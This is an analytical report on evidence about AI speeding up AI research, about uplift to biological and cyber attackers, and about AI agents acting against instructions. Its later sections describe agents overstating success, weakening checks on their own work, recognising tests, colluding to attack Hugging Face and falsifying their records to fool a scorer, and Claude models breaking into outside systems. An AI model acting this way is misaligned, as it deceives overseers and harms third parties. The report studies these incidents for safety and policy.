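The second step is the easiest to dispute because it assumes that faster researchers can make up for a fixed supply of experiments. Demirer and colleagues' study of programmers found that extra code was a poor substitute for human effort. If researchers' work and experiments substitute for each other as poorly as code and human effort did in that study, and carry equal weight, even infinitely fast researchers would speed up discovery by only 26%. AI could then explain a doubling only if it also helped Anthropic run more experiments or choose better ones. METR had relevant data, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

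Cotra finds it striking that her figure is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. According to The Indian Express, staff who used the company's best internal model said on average, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model.

A 12-fold gain is hard to reconcile with an ordinary working day. If the mix of work stayed the same, meetings, decisions, waiting for results and everything else that AI does not speed up could have taken at most 40 minutes of the old eight-hour day. Some staff may have been thinking only of the tasks they give to AI. METR found the reports challenging to interpret, so their closeness to Cotra's tenfold figure adds little support for her figure.

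### What staff say and what they produce

In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR was sceptical of these estimates, and it has good reason to distrust self-reports. In a trial in early 2025, it found that experienced developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it was making them faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19% figure can't be applied to 2026, but workers may still misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

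Anthropic has relied on a staff survey before, when it argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found the evidence inadequate, because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it. METR still accepted the conclusion, because it had found in its own tests that the model could not do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field.

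Around the same time, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, questioned whether AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Under its strict definition, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them all and have its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour, in meetings as well as coding. It called a gain that large very unlikely, and said that believing in one would mean expecting powerful AI much sooner. Survey questions that used this definition would at least get comparable answers.

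Counts of code have the opposite problem, because they are precise but measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise would still mean that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher gets done. But among the developers Demirer and colleagues studied, releases rose far less than commits, so some of Anthropic's extra code may not have led to better models.

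### Doubts about the doubling

The most serious weakness of METR's assessment is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That may be true, but people who doubt that AI is speeding up research have little reason to be persuaded by evidence they can't see.

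The ratio of 1.9 also depends on the old rate. METR listed the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If it was 25% below normal, for example, the new pace would be about 1.4 times the normal one. The estimate of 1.4 that includes other companies' models supports this possibility. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. If so, its progress should slow now that it has reached the front.

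Faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that Naam summarises. This does not directly contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in other spending, such as on staff, data and experiments. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests two further reasons for the large jump made by one model, Mythos Preview. The model may have been bigger, in which case later models could return to a slower trend, and Anthropic may have tuned it more closely to the benchmarks in its own index.

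The apparent acceleration may also depend on the kinds of task in the index. Epoch AI found signs of acceleration in three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easy to train models on them by trial and error. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. It noted that some growth rates had risen again recently, that more research tasks were being automated, and that gains on the index had sometimes understated gains in practice. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research much faster but not yet twice as fast, and that its most concrete tests were saturating. METR concluded that Anthropic's report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according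 to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company reaches when progress runs, or looks likely to run, at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The dispute about whether the old baseline was too slow therefore affects whether Anthropic's own rules already apply.

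### Research without an answer key

Choosing what to study is a large part of research, and it can't be scored automatically. Models' results on this kind of work are much less impressive. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote AI as Normal Technology, welcomed the more open-ended tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

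In a similar test, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index at the time, so a high score does not guarantee work that an employer would accept. Earlier in 2026, METR had also found that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

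Naam draws on data from inside AI companies. At OpenAI, models succeeded 80% of the time on real research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. At Google the figure was about nine minutes. The task lengths predicted from the benchmark index were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Some of the gap arises because METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may do the same task up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave a gap of three or four times.

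The short tasks do not by themselves contradict METR's finding, because people can hand over many 16-minute jobs in a day and combine the results themselves, which is how Anthropic's staff said they work. Naam's stronger point is that from June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could do grew much more slowly than the benchmarks or the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. One possible reason is that researchers give better models harder and vaguer tasks, which would hide some of the progress.

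People who expect rapid acceleration reply that models soon pass tests like these. They can point to the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks at Anthropic, where Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76% in May 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. Those figures come from the company, and even a vaguely described coding task produces a program that people can run. A failure in November 2026 also shows only how good the models were then. A single test that every model fails can't measure how quickly they are improving, which is what the disagreement about acceleration concerns.

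### Measurements that would decide between the two readings

On the first reading, AI is speeding up AI research in general, and the effect will grow. On the second, Anthropic had a one-time gain, mostly on work that computers can check automatically. Four measurements would distinguish the two readings.

| Measurement | AI is speeding up research in general | The gain is narrow or temporary |
|---|---|---|
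| Open-ended tests, repeated with each new model | Experts accept more of the AI's work each time | Experts keep rejecting it while benchmark scores rise |
| The same assessment at other AI companies | Progress sped up there too, including at companies that were never behind | Only the companies that were catching up sped up |
| Experiments that assign researchers to different models at random | Newer models save time on choosing ideas as well as on coding | They save time only on tasks with a clear score |
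| Anthropic's rate of progress in 2027 | It stays at twice the old rate or rises | It drifts back towards the old rate |

Repeated open-ended tests need enough attempts to detect the first successes. If experts rejected all of 20 AI-designed evaluations, the true share of useful ones could be as high as 14%. If they rejected all of 100, that upper limit would fall to about 3%. The experts should also judge human work without knowing which work is human and which is AI, because rejections from a panel that rejects nearly everything would be weak evidence about AI.

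Other companies would have to cooperate with outside assessments, and some have started to. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have had access much like that of Anthropic's own risk staff since October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised something similar. An assessment at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be especially useful for testing the catching-up explanation. METR should choose its method in advance, since its estimates for Anthropic ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis.

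METR has already tried random assignment on a small scale. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and up to eight hours of their own working time to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. Because the models were randomly assigned, differences in skill or enthusiasm are much less likely to explain the result than in a staff survey. But the pilot covered one task with a clear score and compared two AI models, so it can't show how fast people would be without AI. A larger version could include tasks such as proposing the next experiment, with experts judging the results instead of measuring the time taken.

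Researchers could also look for effects outside the companies. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR have examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models have raised the rate of discovery. This approach avoids redactions and self-reports, but it misses discoveries that AI companies keep private.

Anthropic's pace in 2027 will probably be the most persuasive evidence, because people can use it without agreeing on what the old baseline should have been. If the pace stayed at its October 2026 level, the testing law in the earlier example would still be 11 months late. If it fell back to the old rate, the law would be a year early and lending software could reasonably come first. If it rose to three times the old rate, the ability would arrive after 16 months and the law would be 20 months late.

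## Whether AI gives attackers abilities they would otherwise lack

A law requiring companies to test models for dangerous abilities is worth passing only if those abilities would help people do harm they couldn't do otherwise. Researchers call this extra help uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the word most often means a change in what people can do because they have access to AI, and that it covers useful abilities as well as harmful ones. Most studies of dangerous uplift look at biological weapons or breaking into computer systems.

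### Compared with what?

Uplift depends on what the comparison group could use. Suppose 2% of untrained people complete a task with textbooks alone, 5% with internet search, 9% with last year's AI model and 10% with this year's. People using this year's model are then five times as likely to succeed as those using textbooks, twice as likely as those using internet search, and about 1.1 times as likely as those using last year's model.

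A company about to release a model tends to care about how much more it helps attackers than the older model does, because they can already use the older one. But if ten models in a row each raised the success rate by 10% over the previous model's, success would end up 2.6 times as likely as at the start, and none of the ten trials comparing a model with its predecessor would have found much uplift. Including a group with only internet access in every trial would show the total uplift.

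Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrates the problem with omitting a control group that works without AI. The company had 20 people write plans for a biological attack, using either its own unreleased model or Kimi K3, another company's model. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Comparing two AI models can't support that conclusion, because both could have helped a lot.

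Anthropic tested its model Mythos Preview on a virology planning task, comparing people who used it with a control group and with people who used the older Opus 4.6. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the company's published test results, the control group scored 0.27 on average and people with the strongest version of Mythos Preview scored 0.68. People with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6.

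Uplift also depends on the attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that people working alone gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can act on the same information by pooling skills and equipment. State programmes may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but a small improvement in their abilities could matter more.

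### From test questions to the laboratory

Scores on knowledge tests are the easiest evidence to collect. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why experiments go wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts scored 22% on average, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices used older models, which explains some of the gap, but they also got less out of those models than they could have.

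In written planning exercises, experts mark plans that people produce with or without AI. Results have changed a lot as models have improved. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial in which Claude 3 gave 30 experts no significant uplift, and a later one with uplift ratios of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. The UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus as those with internet search alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

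Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied a wider range of desk-based work. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and internet search alone. The other 47 had science and programming backgrounds, and each typically did one coding task, with or without AI.

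In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Almost 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and the tasks involved no laboratory work.

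### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the only large trial of novices doing the physical work. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use internet search alone or with the leading AI models. The developers had turned off the models' safety filters for the trial. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus, using a virus not known to cause disease.

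The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Estimated effect on a typical task, pooling all five | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

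AI did help with parts of the work. Participants with it finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, a larger share of them succeeded. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Between week two and week eight, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

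### Why a null result can mislead

Before the trial, the team expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have been plenty to detect a gap that wide. But nearly everyone failed, so the trial could not measure the difference well. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

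The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group, n, uses the two success rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The trial needs 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group, to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 10%. The factor of 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5% significance threshold.

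| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 5% | 20% | 70 |
| 5% | 25% | 50 |

A trial of about 150 people can therefore detect a fourfold or fivefold uplift but will usually miss a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting success by about three-quarters, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

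"No significant uplift" is thus a much weaker statement than "no uplift". But the trial did rule out a true success rate of 27% with AI, since about 21 of the 77 people would then have finished the core tasks, and only four did.

A larger trial might be affordable. The original trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of its senior authors (METR, 2026). At the same cost per person, a trial of 860 people would cost about $10.7 million, though the actual cost would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed. Researchers could also measure tasks that about half of people complete, which makes differences easier to detect, but success on one such task is weaker evidence of whether someone could finish the whole sequence.

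### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Some people took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing. If so, better models would not help novices much. Others thought the mid-2025 models were not good enough.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' notebooks and chats for one core task, in which people had to work out a plan on the computer before any work by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

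So the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%, about twice the 21% calculated from the original count. Many of the other failures came after wrong advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

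If all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who ended up with a good plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how the others would have done.

Many biologists' views of the risk depend on whether an attacker with good advice would still fail for lack of skill. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that an attacker with a 50% chance of success at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all. She argues that AI helps a lot with planning, but most of the remaining steps are physical, so the overall odds stay very low. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest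 route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience is a poor safeguard.

By Olvera's arithmetic, however, if AI raised the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing them all would rise 3.6-fold, from 0.8% to 2.8%. Modest benefits across the steps, like those Hong and colleagues saw at 21 of 22, could therefore make a small risk several times larger, though still small. Whether a 2.8% chance is alarming depends on how many people try. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, says the first thing to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it.

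### Trials that are out of date when they appear

Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, and its results were published six months after it ended. METR proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether quicker benchmark tests still predict what people can do. If a trial found more uplift than expected, companies could tighten their safeguards. This would not help with a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) a company has already published, because anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards.

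The clearest example of a trial made outdated by better models comes from computer security. The research organisation RAND ran it for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, giving 157 people a set of hacking challenges and letting half of them use leading chatbots. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found mostly insignificant gains from AI in completing a whole attack, and hardly anyone completed the harder ones with or without it. On the easiest, AI raised the success rate of novices by 18 percentage points and that of technically skilled people by five. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused.

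Aguirre and colleagues published their study on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents available in April had solved all the same challenges, each in under an hour and for less than $20 in total, when given simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge. The first study was still accurate about the chatbots of 2025, but it would have badly misled a legislator who read it in June as a guide to current risk.

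The two studies measured different things, since nobody in the follow-up was learning to hack. When an agent can do the whole task, the novice's skill matters much less, and the remaining obstacle is installing the software. A jump as sudden as this one is less likely in biology, because laboratory work includes physical steps that are harder to hand over to an agent on a laptop, although automated laboratories could change that.

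### Attacks outside the test

No AI-enabled biological attack has happened, so the evidence on biology comes entirely from tests, but computer security has real cases. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* analyses what appears to be the first publicly known operation in which AI systems by themselves carried out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets. The operation's impact is unknown. Booz Allen (2026), a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, wrote in August that suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. In other cases, including the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent attacked without anyone asking it to.

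Tests had given some warning. An analysis in Just Security, an online policy journal, reports that leading models scored close to zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and 60% by late autumn. In February 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to reach the company's "High" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it could, for example, write working attacks on well-defended systems using zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

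A few cases aren't enough to estimate a rate, and counts of attacks are easy to misread. Suppose 1,000 skilled attackers each make ten attempts a year and 5% succeed, for 500 successful attacks. If AI then lets 20,000 novices make two attempts each and 1% succeed, that adds 400 successful attacks, an 80% increase. Attempts rise fivefold, and the average success rate falls from 5% to 1.8%. The figure that matters for priorities is the number of successful attacks, weighted by the damage they do.

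Investigators also have to work out whether an attack would have succeeded without AI. An AI-run intrusion can look much like a human one, and Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model build on access that another had gained, which would make it harder to tell who did what. Counts of newly found flaws are incomplete too, because attackers have strong reasons to keep the ones they find secret.

### Whether defenders gain as much

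Defenders can use the same models. UK AISI used frontier models to examine its own cloud systems for a limited time and found settings that made the systems less secure than they should have been. Methods with more human involvement gave more useful results. Sperisen and colleagues warn that hacking challenges leave out defence because their targets are passive, and they call for tests with defenders who can detect an attack and respond.

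AI can help both attackers and defenders and still leave defenders worse off. Suppose that after a company announces a flaw in its software, attackers need 60 days to find a way to exploit it, and most customers install the fix within 40. Those customers are protected before attackers can exploit the flaw. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days and the customers' time to 20, the same customers could be exposed for up to 18 days.

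Defenders can search their own software for flaws before releasing it, an advantage this example leaves out. If AI found most flaws at that stage, attackers would have fewer to exploit. The old software that hospitals and local councils still run would remain a problem, especially where nobody is left to repair it.

Researchers could track whether attackers or defenders are gaining more from AI by recording three dates for each serious security flaw: when it became public, when someone first exploited it, and when half of the affected systems had the fix. If the gap between the last two dates grew through 2027, attackers would be gaining more. Researchers wouldn't need to know which attacks used AI.

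### A risk on both lists

Cyberattacks fit among near-term advocates' priorities because existing AI systems can carry them out, and a ransomware attack that closes a hospital harms patients the same day. The risk of biological misuse also comes from existing or imminent systems, but long-term advocates usually treat it as their issue because it has no victims yet and could kill millions.

The Forecasting Research Institute has estimated how far evidence of uplift should change people's view of the biological risk. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results of the laboratory trial came out. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate.

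Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of opinion narrowed. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so the trial may not explain all of the change. Still, opinions shifted more than in the Institute's 2023 project on extinction, where participants barely changed their views after eight weeks of argument.

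Forecasters also estimated the outbreak risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate was 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% succeeded with AI. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the extra 0.4 percentage points would mean 400 more expected deaths in that year, and if it killed ten million, 40,000 more. The rough estimate of deaths from bad chatbot replies was 40 to 4,000 a year, so a near-term advocate who compares expected deaths could put biological misuse first. An advocate who distrusts such probabilities would not be persuaded by the calculation, but might be by a rise in successful attacks on hospitals.

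A trial of 150 people can also detect a fivefold gap, so a repeat with 2026 models would be worth running even at the old size. Another null result would lead most people to give the risk from untrained individuals a lower priority, provided that the participants had learned to use the models well. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to the models.

Long-term advocates would still want to know how much AI helps people with training, because the deadliest scenarios probably involve a skilled team or an insider, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about either. METR thinks trials with expert teams are feasible but much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. Evidence that AI gives such teams little help would remove one of the strongest arguments for putting biological misuse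 near the top of the priority list.

The answer also affects researchers and patients. Anthropic says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biology tasks, and it routes requests on subjects such as virology and toxicology to a weaker model. The company admits that this makes Fable unusable for professional biology and drug development for now. Delays to some research may be justified if the uplift is real, but if it is small, patients are waiting longer for medicines in return for very little protection.

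## Whether AI systems act against their instructions in real use

Unlike biological and cyber misuse, loss of control doesn't require a person who wants to do harm, because the AI system itself does something its developer or user didn't want. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project distrusted long theoretical arguments about this and gave more weight to real cases. Several such cases occurred in 2026, including the Hugging Face intrusion, and people now disagree about what they mean.

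### Staged tests and their limits

The evidence comes from staged tests, rates of misbehaviour in ordinary use, and investigations of particular incidents. In a staged test, researchers write a scenario that tempts a model to break its instructions and count how often it does. In one such test, reported in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), eight of ten model variants had misbehaviour rates above 65%.

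But the rate depends heavily on the scenario. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, into simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

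A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found references to being evaluated in Astra's written reasoning in about half of the runs at the model's highest effort setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

### Coding agents at work

The research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software, some from a public dataset and some from its own work. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, one language model checked each transcript for two kinds of misbehaviour, and a second argued against every case the first had called severe. The agent seriously overstated its success in 1.8% of the public sessions and seriously weakened a check on its own work without permission in 1.9%.

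In one session, a planning tool broke and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent then wrote a list of decisions that the user had supposedly made and saved it for other agents to follow. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, perhaps because their instructions contained many explicit review rules that an agent could break. People also chose different models for different work, so the study can't show whether newer models behave better.

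OpenAI's method does allow that comparison. OpenAI takes real tasks that its staff gave to Codex, its coding agent, and has two models each redo the last turn, while another model simulates the files and tools. A monitor then grades what they did from 0 to 4. Level 3 is misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 is misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. The table converts OpenAI's results for 54,218 tasks into rates per million.

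| Flags per million tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol (the older model) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 | 194,600 | 136,200 |
| Level 3 | 1,350 | 630 |
| Level 4 | None found | None found |

Level 3 flags fell by 53%, from 73 to 34. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 30% to one of about 70%, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol's, but the fall was still about 57% when OpenAI excluded those tasks.

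The trend has not always been downward. OpenAI said when it released GPT-5.6 that the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 had. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* gives a rate for Sol of about 0.25% of tasks, nearly twice the 0.135% that OpenAI reported for the same model in September. The two figures can't be compared directly, because OpenAI had added new categories of misbehaviour in the meantime and the mix of conversations had shifted.

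Transluce reports far higher rates than OpenAI, but it grades whole sessions, while OpenAI grades single turns. If each turn had a 0.135% chance of a severe action, a 14-turn session would have a 1.9% chance of at least one. As with bad chatbot replies, the total number of severe actions can rise while the rate falls if people give agents more work.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, and published the results in May as its first Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises that report. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power.

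METR also judged that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

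This is close to the strongest question in the 2023 project, about AI models copying themselves, acquiring resources and evading shutdown. In early 2026 the answer was still no, at least for evading a determined attempt to shut them down.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

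Like other incident lists, this one is incomplete and can't show how often such incidents happen. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, which may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking challenges, some of which were unintentionally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

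The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scoring program, which they expected to check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have cheated without the attack. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues saw were small, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the scoring program, not people.

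Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert its researchers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

The 700 agents were at most 3.5% of the total of 20,000 or more. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began joined in, although they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. An average over all tasks hides failures that are rare overall but almost certain in particular circumstances. It also counts 700 agents working together as 700 separate mistakes.

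Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They relied on AI agents to read much of the evidence, though they describe these agents as often unreliable, and they couldn't run the internal model most involved in the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded three questions: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse. The dispute about what the attack means depends largely on the answers to these questions.

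### Four break-ins by Claude

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which versions of its model Claude broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the systems as real.

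In July Anthropic described the incidents it had found by then as closer to operational failures, because the models had often reasoned that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still continued unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

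Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Dividing the seven known runs (four from one incident) by 481 million understates how often this happens when a model has the opportunity, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed even possible signs of internet access, and far fewer would have combined a hacking task with an open connection. In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%.

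### Faults to fix or signs of something worse

One reading is that these are ordinary software faults with known causes that engineers can remove, namely impossible tasks, unsealed networks and broken monitoring. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, and that its models never pursued anything beyond the exercise they were given.

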